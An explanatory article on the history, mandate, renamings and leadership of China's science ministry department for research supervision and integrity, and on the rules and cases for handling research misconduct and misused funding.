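# China's Department of Science and Technology Supervision and Integrity Building

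## How the department was created in 2018 and what it was told to do

The Department of Science and Technology Supervision and Integrity Building (科技监督与诚信建设司) began in 2018 as a new unit of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which draws up research policy and coordinates the state's research programmes. The department has handled research misconduct, checks on publicly funded projects and, later, the ethics of science and technology, a field that now covers some research on artificial intelligence. It has since changed its name.

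A department (司) is a division of a Chinese ministry's headquarters. It has its own head, staff and field of work, but it acts through the ministry. Under the ministry's *Measures for Administrative Penalties* (科学技术部行政处罚实施办法, 2023), a department may open a case in its own field, collect evidence and propose a decision, but only the ministry may impose the penalty. This makes the department's work hard to trace, because almost everything carries the ministry's name and readers often have to work out which department was responsible for a given document.

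The department's powers come from the science ministry's 2018 provisions on functions, internal departments and staffing, a type of document Chinese officials call the "three fixings" (三定). The environment ministry's provisions of the same year (生态环境部职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定, 2018) show the usual pattern. They first cite a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the Party's plan for reforming institutions, and the State Council restructuring plan approved by the National People's Congress. They then set the ministry's rank and list its duties. None of the cited authorities is a statute, so the leadership can add or remove tasks by reorganising the government, without amending any law on science. In its 2023 budget (科学技术部2023年度部门预算), the science ministry listed its functions and departments "for now" under the existing provisions and expected to revise the figures after the next reform.

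### Who did the work before 2018

The ministry had rules on research misconduct more than a decade before the department was created in 2018. In November 2006 the minister, Xu Guanhua, signed the ministry's trial *Measures for Handling Research Misconduct in State Science and Technology Programmes* (国家科技计划实施中科研不端行为处理办法, 2006), which took effect on 1 January 2007. They covered people who proposed, recommended or carried out projects in the state programmes the ministry managed, from application to final acceptance, but not scientists who fabricated data in research funded from other sources.

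The ministry defined misconduct as a breach of the norms recognised by the scientific community. Its list included false information about a researcher's titles, career or earlier work; plagiarism; fabricated or falsified data; violations of informed consent and privacy in research on people; violations of the rules protecting laboratory animals; and a catch-all category for other misconduct. The ministry, the science authorities of other sectors and of the provinces, and the institution that held the project were each responsible for investigating cases within their own remit. The ministry handled cases with major impact itself and could bring in other government bodies. Anyone could report a suspicion, preferably under their own name, and investigators had to distinguish misconduct from legitimate academic dispute.

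A second strand of work concerned money and the people who administer it. On 29 December 2015 the ministry and the Ministry of Finance issued provisional provisions on supervising centrally funded research programmes (中央财政科技计划（专项、基金等）监督工作暂行规定, 2015). The provisions define supervision as inspecting how programmes, projects and funds are run, pressing for improvement, and holding people to account. Their list of what to supervise begins with the government departments that manage the programmes, whereas the 2006 rules focused on applicants and project teams. In July 2016 the ministry's General Office issued a plan for the ministry's own share of the supervision, citing corruption risk, management risk and the safety of public funds. It addressed the plan to every department in the ministry and to the Party discipline inspectors stationed there.

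The file numbers of these two documents suggest that the ministry's policy department handled them. The 2015 provisions carry the number 国科发政〔2015〕471号, in which 国科 abbreviates the ministry's name, 发 marks a document that the ministry issued, and 政 is the first character of the word for policy (政策). The year and a serial number follow. The 2016 plan has 国科办政, with 办 for the General Office and the same 政.

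After 2018, the character 监, from the word for supervision (监督), appears in the ministry's document numbers. A 2020 notice from the ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation (关于进一步压实…科研诚信主体责任的通知), on the integrity duties of institutions that receive programme money, is numbered 国科发监〔2020〕203号. The misconduct rules that the ministry issued with 21 other bodies in 2022 also have 监 in their number. Documents in other fields are numbered in the same way. For example, the number of a 2019 call for applications to bring in foreign experts has 专, from the word for expert (专家).

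The attribution is inferred from this pattern. A prefix suggests which department handled the paper, but it doesn't show who wrote the text or made the decision. This is a real limitation for the 2022 rules, which had 22 signatories. The method also fails for ministerial orders, such as the 2006 rules, because they carry a plain order number.

### March and May 2018

On 21 March 2018 Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Party Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (深化党和国家机构改革方案, 2018), which set out a reorganisation that cut the number of ministerial-level bodies by eight. The reorganisation enlarged the science ministry. According to the British Council's *Chinese government restructuring increases the role of Ministry of Science and Technology*, the ministry's most important addition was the State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs,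 until then a separate agency for recruiting specialists from abroad. Formally, the government dissolved the old ministry and formed a new one from the two bodies. That summer the ministry said it was still carrying out the change.

Policy on research integrity was changing at the same time. At its first meeting, on 28 March, the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform approved the *Opinions on Further Strengthening Research Integrity* (关于进一步加强科研诚信建设的若干意见, 2018). The General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, the top secretariats of the Party and the government, jointly issued these "Opinions", which are in fact instructions, and told every region and department to carry them out. Xinhua published the full text on 30 May.

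The General Offices acknowledged that weak points remained and that breaches still occurred from time to time. They called for zero tolerance with no exempt areas, for prevention alongside punishment, and for self-discipline alongside outside supervision. They also made research integrity part of building the social credit system, the state's project for recording and rewarding trustworthy conduct. In the same text, they asked officials to tolerate failure, on the grounds that research proceeds by trial and error and nobody can fix its path in advance. To follow both instructions, officials would have to distinguish honest failure from misconduct, which is harder than either instruction implies.

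The division of responsibility mattered most for the future department. The ministry became responsible for the natural sciences, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, became responsible for philosophy and the social sciences. The trial *Rules for Investigating and Handling Research Integrity Cases* (科研诚信案件调查处理规则（试行）) of 2019 applied the same division to individual cases. Each body coordinates investigations in its own fields and may organise a joint investigation when a serious case attracts wide public attention or involves several institutions.

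The social sciences also got their own coordinating conference. Its 2019 measures (哲学社会科学科研诚信建设实施办法) carry the names of seven bodies, including the Party's propaganda department, the Ministry of Education and the science ministry. So the science ministry has a seat in the conference, but in principle the Academy coordinates cases such as a fabricated sociology survey.

### The four tasks

On 19 September 2018, the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily described the department as newly established. Its article *Science and technology supervision* (2018) lists two tasks for the department: building the system for supervising and evaluating science and technology, and managing scientific appraisal. The wording closely matches the start of the ninth duty in the ministry-wide list, which the ministry reprints in its accounts for 2020 (科学技术部2020年度部门决算, 2021). That duty also includes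 guiding the reform of evaluation and coordinating research integrity, but it assigns all four tasks to the ministry as a whole. The department's name and internal divisions are the evidence that it was also given the last two.

The first phrase, 科技监督评价体系建设, is about constructing a system, which would mean rules, procedures and records more than individual inspections. The department also had a part in inspections. Under the ministry's 2022 disclosure list, which sets out what the ministry must publish and who must publish it, the Supervision Department (监督司, the unit's short name) must announce the scope, content and method of random checks on programme projects before inspectors go on site. The list is one of the few published documents in which the ministry assigns the department a task by name.

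The department was also told to manage "related" science and technology assessments (相关科技评估管理). Assessment means judging how well a programme, project or institution has performed, whereas supervision means checking whether people followed the rules. The word "related" leaves it unclear which assessments were included. The ministry's affiliated institutions included an evaluation centre and a service centre for supervising research funds, which could do the technical work outside headquarters. The accounts list both centres but do not identify which department directed them.

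In the third task, the ministry only *guides* (指导) the reform of how China evaluates science, whereas it is *responsible for* (负责) the supervision system. The General Offices set out the reform in their 2018 opinions on project review, the evaluation of researchers and the assessment of institutions (关于深化项目评审、人才评价、机构评估改革的意见), often shortened to the "three evaluations". They called for fewer and simpler reviews, with different standards for different kinds of research, so that scientists could concentrate on their work. The department must have shared this work, since the ministry's twelfth duty, on scientific personnel, also covers the evaluation of researchers and their incentives.

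The department's 2018 mandate uses the verb *coordinate* (统筹) for research integrity, which fits a field with many participants. Universities and institutes investigate their own staff, funders have their own sanctions, and the police and courts handle breaches that are also crimes. A department inside one ministry could not command all of these bodies, and the mandate does not suggest that it should.

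The ninth duty is too broad to serve as the department's job description, because it also covers the national innovation survey, a reporting system for research results and the protection of scientific secrets. In the 2022 disclosure list, the survey's reports belong mainly to the planning department and several affiliated institutions. Some of the ministry's other duties also sound like the department's work. Under the third, the ministry leads in setting up a mechanism to coordinate, assess and oversee project funds, and supervises how the central programmes are carried out. It is unclear from the accounts how the ministry split that work between this department and the department for resource allocation and management.

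The seventeenth duty comes closest to explaining why the ministry wanted this department. Government departments were to stop running individual research projects and hand everything from receiving applications to final acceptance to professional management agencies. In exchange, the ministry would strengthen research integrity and supervision during and after projects. Once the ministry no longer picked and managed projects itself, it needed another way to know what happened to the money. It spent about 54.1 billion yuan in 2020, 98 per cent of it on projects, according to its accounts, which include programme funds for the whole country. The National Natural Science Foundation, a big funder, came under the ministry's management but kept the day-to-day supervision of its own grants.

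On paper, none of this changed for nearly five years. The March 2023 budget lists the same duties and the same 17 internal bodies, with the department fifth.

### Reasons, divisions and names

China Daily's September article also gives reasons for the new department. It cites inefficiency, abuse of power and the fraudulent transfer of benefits in research programmes, and says that corruption cases had often come to light. It adds that many researchers complained that official paperwork hindered their research and made them less able to innovate. The article is weak evidence of the planners' motives, because it comes from a column that explains Chinese phrases to language learners and attributes none of these reasons to a named official. But the ministry's own documents are consistent with its account. The 2016 plan had already named corruption risk, and the "three evaluations" reform was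 a response to the paperwork.

The two complaints are hard to address together, because the obvious remedy for fraud is more paperwork. As far as the seventeenth duty shows, the 2018 approach was to require fewer approvals at the start and do more checks later. Random inspection suits that approach because most projects are not inspected in a given year. The founding documents don't show whether researchers ended up with less paperwork.

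The ministry's English website lists four divisions inside the department: General Affairs and Coordination, Supervision, Research Integrity, and Evaluation and Assessment. The first coordinates the others, and the divisions follow the tasks of 2018 fairly closely. None is named for ethics, but the 2006 rules already treated violations of consent and animal protection as misconduct, and the 2019 trial rules did the same for breaches of research ethics in general. Officials in the integrity division could therefore encounter ethical violations as misconduct cases, after the fact, well before ethics review became a larger part of the department's work.

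The same website calls the unit the Department of Supervision and Scientific Integrity. China Daily called it the "science and technology supervision and credit construction department", where "credit" does not refer to lending. The confusion comes from 诚信, a word for honesty and good faith that Chinese officials also use when writing about social credit. Another China Daily column, from June 2018, translates the policy itself (科研诚信建设) as "scientific research honesty construction". Anyone searching in English has to try several of these names.

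## The 2023 reform, the department's new names and its known leaders

The department came to be known by more names after March 2023, when China's leadership reorganised the science ministry for the second time in five years. On 7 March Xiao Jie, secretary-general of the State Council, presented the government's part of the reform to the National People's Congress. Xiao cited international competition in science and outside attempts to contain China, and said the country had to organise its leadership and management of science better. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the full *Plan for Reforming Party and State Institutions* (党和国家机构改革方案, 2023), which was published on 16 March. Central bodies had until the end of 2023 to carry it out, and local ones until the end of 2024.

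### A Party commission above the ministry

The plan created the Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会), a decision-making and coordinating body of the Party's Central Committee. The commission considers major strategies, plans and policies for science, decides on strategic tasks and large research projects, plans the national laboratories and coordinates military with civilian research. It replaced four older leading groups. According to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023), the commission reports directly to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over the ministry. The plan names no members, but Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* presumed that Xi Jinping would lead the commission.

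The commission has no separate staff office. The restructured ministry "as a whole" (整体) does that work, whereas a finance commission created by the same plan got its own office, which ranks among the Party's central institutions. The ministry also remains part of the State Council, so its officials now serve both a government ministry and a Party commission.

Sun Yutao, a professor at Dalian University of Technology who studies research funding, explained in Nikkei Asia's *The remaking of China's Science and Technology Ministry* (2023) why this arrangement is attractive. The ministry had limited power to coordinate other ministries of the same rank, but the commission ranks high enough to coordinate them. The department had the same difficulty with research integrity, and the commission's backing may help the ministry get other ministries to act on misconduct. But research integrity is not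 among the commission's listed tasks, and the plan does not assign the office work to particular departments of the ministry.

### What the ministry gave up

The science ministry handed rural science policy to the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs. Planning of science for social development went to several bodies, including the environment ministry and the National Health Commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took over policy on high-tech industry, science parks and technology markets. The work of attracting foreign specialists, the science ministry's main gain in 2018, went to the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security. Four of the science ministry's 17 internal bodies had worked largely in these fields. The plan also cut staff quotas across central Party and government bodies by 5 per cent.

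According to Nikkei Asia, Xiao told the Congress that the ministry would no longer take part in evaluating and managing individual research projects. Instead, it would guide and supervise the professional agencies that manage them, oversee how projects were carried out and evaluate the results. The written plan is vaguer, providing only for "adjusting" (调整) the ministry's coordination of the central programmes and its coordination and assessment of project funds.

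Part of this promise dated from the 2018 provisions. Yet in March 2023 the ministry still had four affiliated centres that ran and assessed projects and managed their funds. The reform moved the rural technology centre to the agriculture ministry and the biotechnology centre to the National Health Commission. The other two, the centre for high-technology research and the one for Agenda 21 (the United Nations programme on sustainable development), went to the National Natural Science Foundation. The ministry still manages the foundation, so it kept some authority over these two centres.

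Nikkei Asia reports that three well-known scientists called in 2004 for the ministry to give up either making policy or managing research money. Li Xia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University welcomed the 2023 reform as a return to policymaking, but said "the biggest part of money remains untouched" because the ministry would keep the National Science and Technology Major Project, worth tens of billions of yuan.

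### Which supervision duties stayed

The duties the ministry kept explicitly include two of the department's fields: building the supervision and evaluation system, and research integrity. The table compares the plan with the duties listed in the ministry's March 2023 budget, which still followed the 2018 provisions.

| Duty in the March 2023 budget | Treatment in the reform plan |
|---|---|
| Building the system for supervising and evaluating science and technology | Kept by name |
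| Managing related assessments | Not mentioned |
| Guiding the reform of how China evaluates science | Not mentioned |
| Coordinating research integrity | Kept as "building research integrity" (科研诚信建设) |
| Coordinating and assessing project funds | To be adjusted |
| Overseeing project funds (监管) | Not mentioned |

A duty's absence from the list of retained duties proves little, because the list ends with "and other related duties" (等相关职责). The treatment of project funds is more informative. The 2023 budget groups coordination, assessment and oversight together in the ministry's third duty, but the planners singled out only coordination and assessment for adjustment. Together with Xiao's statement, this suggests that supervision became one of the ministry's main remaining means of controlling projects that other bodies now select and manage. The ministry's evaluation centre and its service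 centre for supervising research funds were not among the four centres that moved.

The retained duties do not include science ethics. The plan addresses it in the part on the Party commission, which puts the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (国家科技伦理委员会) under the commission's leadership. The committee had been a coordinating body of the State Council and became an "academic" and "professional" committee of experts. *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the committee a "commission".

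The consultancy China Policy took the change to mean that the ethics committee now reports directly to the new Party commission. The plan explicitly requires only a different group of experts, the National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, to report, though the Party commission's leadership of the ethics committee probably has much the same effect. The ministry remained close to the ethics committee because it does the Party commission's office work. The plan does not assign the committee's affairs to any particular department.

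### The budget and structure after the reform

The reform greatly reduced the ministry's budget. Its March 2023 budget provided 60.12 billion yuan for science and technology. Trivium China's *MoST R&D budget cut* (2024) put the 2024 figure at 24.16 billion, about 60 per cent lower, although the central government's total research budget rose by 10 per cent. The foundation's budget rose most, by 22 billion yuan, or 51 per cent.

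The drop was from an unusually high total in 2023, when the ministry's budget included about 12.7 billion yuan carried over from 2022, two-thirds more than the carry-over a year earlier. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with Li's view that the reform had left most of the money untouched.

The foundation already supervised its own grants. It is unclear whether the foundation also took over routine supervision of the programmes run by the two centres it received, or whether the department still inspects them.

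The ministry's budgets for 2024 to 2026 should list its revised duties, but these documents are hard to find on the open web. It is therefore unclear whether the ministry rewrote its ninth duty, on supervision and integrity, or added ethics to the list.

A January 2026 copy of *Departments and Offices*, a page on MOST's English website, lists 15 bodies, compared with 17 in the March 2023 budget. The General Office, the international cooperation and personnel departments, the Party committee and the bureau for retired staff kept their names. The page lists Departments I to X in place of the other twelve departments, without describing their functions.

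### From Supervision Department to Department X

In December 2023, nine months after the reform, the unit issued a guide to responsible research under the name Supervision Department (科技部监督司). It sent the guide to provincial and city science authorities as document 国科督函〔2023〕15号 (督 is from the word for supervision, and 函 means letter). The document is headed as a letter from a department of the ministry, so the department is explicitly responsible for it.

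The Supervision Department (科技部监督司, 2024) used the same name on its model integrity rules for research institutions, dated October 2024. An official explanation of the rules confirms that the department wrote them.

"Supervision Department" may not have been a new title. The ministry had already used it in its 2022 disclosure list, when the department still had its full 2018 name. The documents of 2023 and 2024 could therefore reflect either a formal renaming or the continued use of an abbreviation.

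The date of the switch to numbers is also uncertain. A search listing gives one copy of the English list of numbered departments a date of 21 December 2024, about two months after the model rules. If that date is right, the ministry had adopted the numbers by then, at least in English. The old and new names may have overlapped.

The numbered name appears in Chinese in *科技部组织召开2026年全国科技监督工作会*, a news item published by the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) on 5 June 2026. The newspaper reported that Department X (科技部十司) held the year's national meeting on science and technology supervision in Guangzhou from 1 to 3 June. Vice Minister Qiu Yong attended and set out requirements for building the supervision system, supervising projects, strengthening research integrity and governing science ethics.

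No known official text identifies Department X as the renamed Supervision Department. The identification is based on the close match between their functions. The Supervision Department's original name included both supervision and integrity, and by 2023 its guide to responsible research also had a chapter on ethics review. The ministry would be unlikely to give a national supervision meeting to a department that did not handle supervision.

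Despite the match, Department X may not be exactly the same unit. The ministry went from twelve departments to ten in this part of its structure, so it must have merged or abolished some, and Department X could have gained or lost tasks. Research evaluation, which had its own division in the original department, does not appear among the topics of Qiu's speech, though the two-sentence report of the speech may have left it out. The department cannot be identified by its number either, because it was listed fourth of the twelve in the 2023 budget and the ministry evidently did not number them in that order.

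### Named leaders

The ministry has published few names for the department. The known record, including the ministers above it, is as follows:

- **Before the numbered departments (undated page):** Dai Guoqing, Director-General, and Feng Chujian, Deputy Director-General. Both names come from the ministry's older English page on the department. The page still shows the structure set up in 2018, but it gives no dates of appointment.
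- **March 2026:** Yin Hejun, minister and secretary of the ministry's Party leading group, with four vice ministers: Long Teng, Chen Jiachang, Lin Xin and Qiu Yong. These names come from a copy of MOST's *Leadership* page.
- **1 to 3 June 2026:** Qiu Yong, who addressed the Guangzhou meeting as vice minister and member of the Party leading group.

Qiu's speech suggests that supervision, integrity and ethics fall within Qiu's portfolio. The leadership page lists the vice ministers' titles but not their responsibilities, so it does not confirm this.

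The same page lists Gao Bo as chief inspector of the discipline inspection and supervision office at the ministry. That office belongs to the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the National Commission of Supervision, which investigate officials. It is separate from the department, although both have "supervision" in their names. Dou Xiankang, president of the National Natural Science Foundation, also sits on the ministry's Party leading group.

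Neither of the newer English pages names a head of Department X. It is also unclear whether or when Dai and Feng left their posts.

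## How misconduct and misused research funding are handled

Two sets of rules cover most cases in the department's field. The *Rules for Investigating and Handling Research Misconduct* (科研失信行为调查处理规则, 2022) cover breaches of research norms, such as faked data and bought papers, regardless of who funded the research. Order 24, a ministry regulation, covers a wider range of violations in science and technology activities, including those by careless programme managers, biased reviewers and dishonest auditors. A researcher who fakes results in a state project can fall under both.

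The ministry issued the 2022 rules together with 21 other members of the joint conference on research integrity. The ministry started the conference in 2007, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2022). Its members include Party, government and military bodies, the supreme court, the national prosecutors' office and the main scientific organisations. They agree on integrity policy, set a yearly work plan and organise joint investigations. Through the conference, the ministry can agree on common rules with bodies it has no power to command.

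### A misconduct case from report to appeal

The 2022 rules list seven kinds of misconduct and a catch-all category. The first is plagiarism, and the second is fabricating research or faking or trading data. The third covers buying papers or project documents, having others write or submit them, and inventing peer reviewers. The fourth is using deceit, bribery or favours to win grants, awards or posts, and the fifth is fraud in obtaining ethics approval. The last two are authorship without a real contribution and bad publishing practice, such as duplicate papers and irrelevant citations. Buying data means paying for the results of an experiment nobody has done. Researchers may still pay a laboratory for tests, or commission an experiment they cannot do themselves, if they supply the plan and receive the original records.

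Anyone may report a suspicion to the suspect's employer, the authority above it, the funder or the journal. The report must identify a suspect, describe clear facts and offer evidence or a lead that investigators can check. The rules encourage people to give their names but do not require it. The institution that receives the report has 15 working days to decide whether to take the case. It must also act on leads from the media, journals and its own checks.

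The investigator depends on the type of case:

| Suspected misconduct | Who leads the investigation |
|---|---|
| By an individual, as a general rule | The person's current employer |
| In a published paper | The first institution listed for the first corresponding author, or the current employer if that is different |
| In a thesis | The institution that awarded the degree |
| In a publicly funded project | The body that manages the programme |
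| In an application for an award or talent title | The body that manages the award or title |
| By an institution or its head | The authority above it |

In the administrative part of the investigation, the institution checks original data, contracts and invoices, and looks at who profited. In the academic part, its academic committee or a panel of at least five experts judges the scientific questions. At least two investigators must attend each interview. Investigators may have an experiment repeated and, if the person who made the report agrees, may bring the two sides face to face. They have six months to finish, and any extension should not normally exceed another six.

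Penalties range from a formal talk about research integrity to the loss of projects, titles, degrees and eligibility for public funding. Institutions weigh the deception, the harm, any earlier offences and the suspect's attitude, and place the case at one of four levels. The lowest carries no ban, and the other three carry bans of less than three years, three to five years, and more than five years. The first five kinds of misconduct cannot be placed at the lowest level. However, authors who retract a paper before anyone reports it may escape punishment if it has done little harm.

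Either the person who made the report or the person penalised may appeal within 15 working days. The first appeal goes back to the institution that made the decision, which must appoint a new team or an outside body. A second appeal goes to the authority above it, whose decision is final. Someone who has accepted a penalty can ask for a reduction after making a pledge in the national media or a major contribution to the country. Allowing reductions for major contributions is likely to help eminent scientists most.

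### The ministry's role and the changes since 2019

The ministry decides few of these cases. Under the 2022 rules it keeps its coordinating role in the natural sciences, publicises major cases and shares the job of interpreting the rules with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It also receives the decision and investigation report whenever an institution enters someone in the national database of serious misconduct. The rules do not require the ministry to approve an institution's verdict.

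The rules do not mention the department, but its director-general, Dai Guoqing, explained them to Science and Technology Daily in 2022. His explanation is stronger evidence of the department's connection to the revision than the file number is. By then, the ministry's website had carried 21 batches of misconduct notices, covering 1,422 people.

Dai said the revision kept the framework, basic procedure and scale of penalties of the 2019 trial rules, which 20 bodies had issued. It added seven kinds of misconduct, including the purchase of experimental data, authorship without a contribution and duplicate publication. It also made entry in the database a separate penalty and normally limited extensions of investigations to six months, down from a year.

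The 2022 rules also made two less obvious changes. The trial rules treated any breach of research ethics as misconduct, whereas the 2022 rules mention only fraud in the approval process and leave other breaches to a catch-all clause. The trial rules also allowed permanent bans at the highest level. The 2022 rules dropped the word "permanent" but set no upper limit on bans, so institutions have continued to ban people for life.

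### One paper, two different bans

On 10 July 2026, the National Health Commission published a notice covering 28 cases of misconduct. The state broadcaster's news service printed it in full (央视新闻, *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例*, 2026). The first case concerns a paper from a hospital in Shanxi province, published in a journal in March 2022. The investigation found trading in experimental data.

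The corresponding author received a ten-year ban on publicly funded research, and the first author a three-year ban. Both lost eligibility for awards and talent titles for the same periods and were entered in the database. A third author received no penalty because the investigation found no misconduct by that author. The two penalised authors had published another paper with the same fault two years after the first. The hospital combined the cases and applied only the heaviest penalty.

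According to the notice, the authors' institution imposed the penalties under the 2022 rules. The Health Commission published the outcome, and the notice mentions the science ministry only in the rules' file number.

The two bans come from different levels of the scale. A ten-year ban is possible only at the highest level, while a three-year ban belongs to the level below it, because the rules include exactly three years in the "three to five" band. The hospital also barred the corresponding author from reviewing for five years, which fits the lower of the two levels. The notice does not include a reason for combining penalties from different levels.

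The ten-year term probably comes from the Health Commission's own policy. *让学术圈“不能假、不敢假、不想假”* (2026), an article by Zhang Qian in the newspaper China Youth Daily, describes a plan that the commission's General Office issued early in 2026. The plan sets a ten-year ban for offences such as faking data and buying papers from businesses known as "paper mills", and a lifetime ban for anyone who commits them after the plan's publication. Some hospitals have gone further. In the July notice, a hospital in Jiangxi banned two authors for life over papers published between 2021 and 2024.

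Penalties for similar acts still vary. On 5 November 2026, the Health Commission published a further notice covering 12 paper-mill cases. In one, another Shanxi hospital gave a five-year ban to an author who had bought data for a paper that was never published. The failure to publish may explain the lighter penalty, but penalties are likely to vary somewhat even between identical cases because so many institutions apply the scale.

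### Order 24 and misused funding

A scandal over retractions from the journal *Tumor Biology* led to the ministry's second set of rules, Order 19 (科学技术活动违规行为处理暂行规定), in force from September 2020. In its 2019 drafting note, the ministry said that its handling of that case and others had given supervision "teeth", and that it now wanted a uniform standard. It revised the rules in February 2026 as Order 24 (科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定), which took effect on 20 March.

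Order 24 covers agencies that manage programmes for the government, institutions that carry out research, individual researchers, expert reviewers, and outside firms such as auditors and publishers. It leaves government departments and their officials to other authorities, although the 2015 funding rules had put those departments first among the bodies to be supervised.

The order lists 68 violations, including a catch-all for each group; Order 19 had 64. Managers may not put their names on papers from projects they run, and institutions may not subcontract research without permission. Reviewers may not hide a conflict of interest or pass on the material they review. Researchers may not exaggerate results, leave a major project for another employer without permission, or hand in work unrelated to the project. The revision also forbids them from using artificial intelligence to fabricate project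 materials or results.

Science authorities at every level investigate violations, as do the departments in charge of particular programmes or research facilities. They may delegate the inquiry to a managing agency, but must review its findings and decide the penalty themselves. This suits a system in which the ministry no longer manages projects. Order 19 had also required the ministry to coordinate and guide the handling of violations nationwide. Order 24 omits this requirement and names the ministry only as the body that interprets the order, though the ministry can still investigate cases in its own programmes.

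Penalties range from a warning to a ban and entry in the database. For neglect of duty and similar faults, a ban is mandatory if the violation has a considerable negative effect or costs the state at least 300,000 yuan. More serious violations, including fabrication with AI, carry a mandatory ban even if the state loses no money. If minor violations by researchers and their institutions cause no clear harm or loss, the authorities may instead deal with them under the project contract.

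The length of a ban depends mainly on how badly the violation damaged the project's central goals. The bands resemble those for misconduct:

| Ban | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, 2022 rules | Under 3 years | 3 to 5 years | More than 5 years |
| Individuals, Order 24 | Up to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | More than 5 years, up to permanent |
| Institutions, Order 24 | Up to 2 years | 2 to 5 years | More than 5 years, up to permanent |

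Order 19 already had the same bands but few rules on how to investigate. Order 24 adds a full procedure. Investigators have six months, with one possible extension of up to six more. They must also examine whether managers, reviewers or others share the blame. Anyone penalised has 15 days to request an internal review, which should take no more than 60 days, and the penalty stays in force meanwhile.

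People can also seek administrative reconsideration (a formal review by a government body) or go to court, as they could under Order 19. In 2019 the ministry described the penalties as measures for managing research, which it did not consider administrative penalties, but those affected can still go to court. The 2022 misconduct rules contain no comparable reference to court proceedings.

Order 19 listed false claims and the diversion of research funds among researchers' violations. In the most important change for misused money, Order 24 moves embezzlement, diversion and false claims to a closing article on illegal acts. Authorities must handle these acts under the relevant laws, but may follow the order's procedure where those laws allow. Order 24 still lists some financial violations, such as an institution's failure to return money it owes.

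On 13 November 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation filled part of this gap for its own grants by issuing rules on funding violations (国家自然科学基金项目资金违规行为调查处理办法), which include a list of prohibited spending. The foundation receives complaints, organises investigations and decides penalties, while the institutions that hold its grants must investigate their own cases and report them. If the suspect is the institution or its head, the foundation must pass the case to a higher authority.

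An official of the foundation's integrity office told Science and Technology Daily that earlier rules had not properly defined a funding violation or explained how to deal with one. The new list bans invented transactions of any size. It also bars grant holders from paying publication fees to journals on official blacklists or warning lists, or paying to keep patents in force. There is some flexibility for fieldwork, so a geologist can reclaim real petrol and toll costs with a written explanation and the institution's approval.

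### The department's advice to institutions

Institutions do most of the investigating, so the department has tried to shape how they work. In December 2023 it issued a guide to responsible research that covers projects from the choice of topic to publication and supervision. The guide is for reference, so it does not bind researchers by itself.

The guide allows generative AI in research but limits its use at several points:

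- **Grant applications:** researchers may not use it to generate application materials directly.
- **Papers:** authors may not list it as a co-author, and must disclose how they used it. They must label AI-generated content, especially facts and opinions, and explain how they produced it.
- **References:** authors may not use AI-generated references without checking them.
- **Peer review:** reviewers need the organiser's consent and must prevent leaks of the material under review.

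Order 24 later introduced a binding ban on using AI to fabricate material. Letting a chatbot draft an honest grant application goes against the guide but does not clearly violate that ban.

The model rules of October 2024 are more practical, giving institutions ready-made regulations and forms for recording complaints, interviews and decisions. Under the model, first authors submit a checklist and a data register within the 15 days before they send a paper to a journal. The institution checks the data behind all its important papers in cycles of three to five years, a requirement from the May 2018 opinions. Papers that skip the review before publication do not count in evaluations, and the institution does not reimburse their costs. The department's explanation again describes the rules as a reference, so each institution can choose how much to adopt.

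Provinces also write their own rules. In November, 科技日报's *陕西13部门联手为科研诚信立新规* (2026) reported that 13 provincial bodies in Shaanxi had replaced the province's 2021 rules on violations with new integrity measures.

### Retractions, the database and the critics

In November 2025 the ministry and other departments began a campaign against misconduct in retracted papers. Li (2025) reported in *Ministry kicks off a campaign to crack down on misconduct* that it mainly targets natural-science papers by Chinese scholars that international journals have withdrawn. Investigators look for plagiarism, fabrication, paper trading and invented reviewers. The ministry is also to lead permanent monitoring of retractions, and according to the announcement, institutions that shield their researchers will face severe consequences. This threat addresses a weakness in the 2022 rules, which forbid cover-ups and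 require investigators with personal ties to withdraw, but still leave employers with a reputation to protect when they investigate their own staff.

Retractions are an easy place to look for misconduct because a journal has already found something wrong. The campaign is less likely to catch fraud that nobody has noticed. Zhong Weijun, a professor at Southeast University, told China Youth Daily in July 2026 that skilfully faked data can be hard to discover quickly.

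Zhong and the other specialists the newspaper interviewed thought China had enough rules and that the problem was often enforcement. Some said that project leaders and academic committees struggle to check the data behind every paper. Yuan Junpeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences added that journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid, tend to assume the data are real. Yuan, Zhong and a third specialist, who spoke under a pseudonym, thought some researchers risk misconduct because they do not expect serious punishment.

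Zhong and the pseudonymous specialist also criticised the rewards for publishing. Papers bring titles, pay, resources and power, and both thought such large gains tempt researchers into fraud. Zhong wanted looser management of researchers and more modest incentives. If this view is right, heavier penalties will solve only part of the problem, because they leave the rewards unchanged.

The government has so far responded mostly with more checks and wider penalties. According to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), Vice Minister Qiu Yong said at a press conference on 29 September 2026 that the ministry would put more pressure on research institutions, strengthen prevention and routine management, and punish and publicise misconduct more strictly. Qiu also said that officials consult the database when they approve projects, elect members of the national academies and give awards, and that people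 with a record can face joint penalties from several authorities. A 2018 memorandum between 41 bodies lists 43 such measures, which extend to civil-service recruitment and bank credit.

Qiu gave no figures for the retraction campaign in the reported remarks. The minister, Yin Hejun, said at the same press conference that 123 universities and research institutes were testing new ways to evaluate researchers. Yin presented the trials as a policy for developing talent, separately from Qiu's measures against misconduct.

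## The 2023 ethics review measures and their reach into AI

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, an offence under China's general criminal law.

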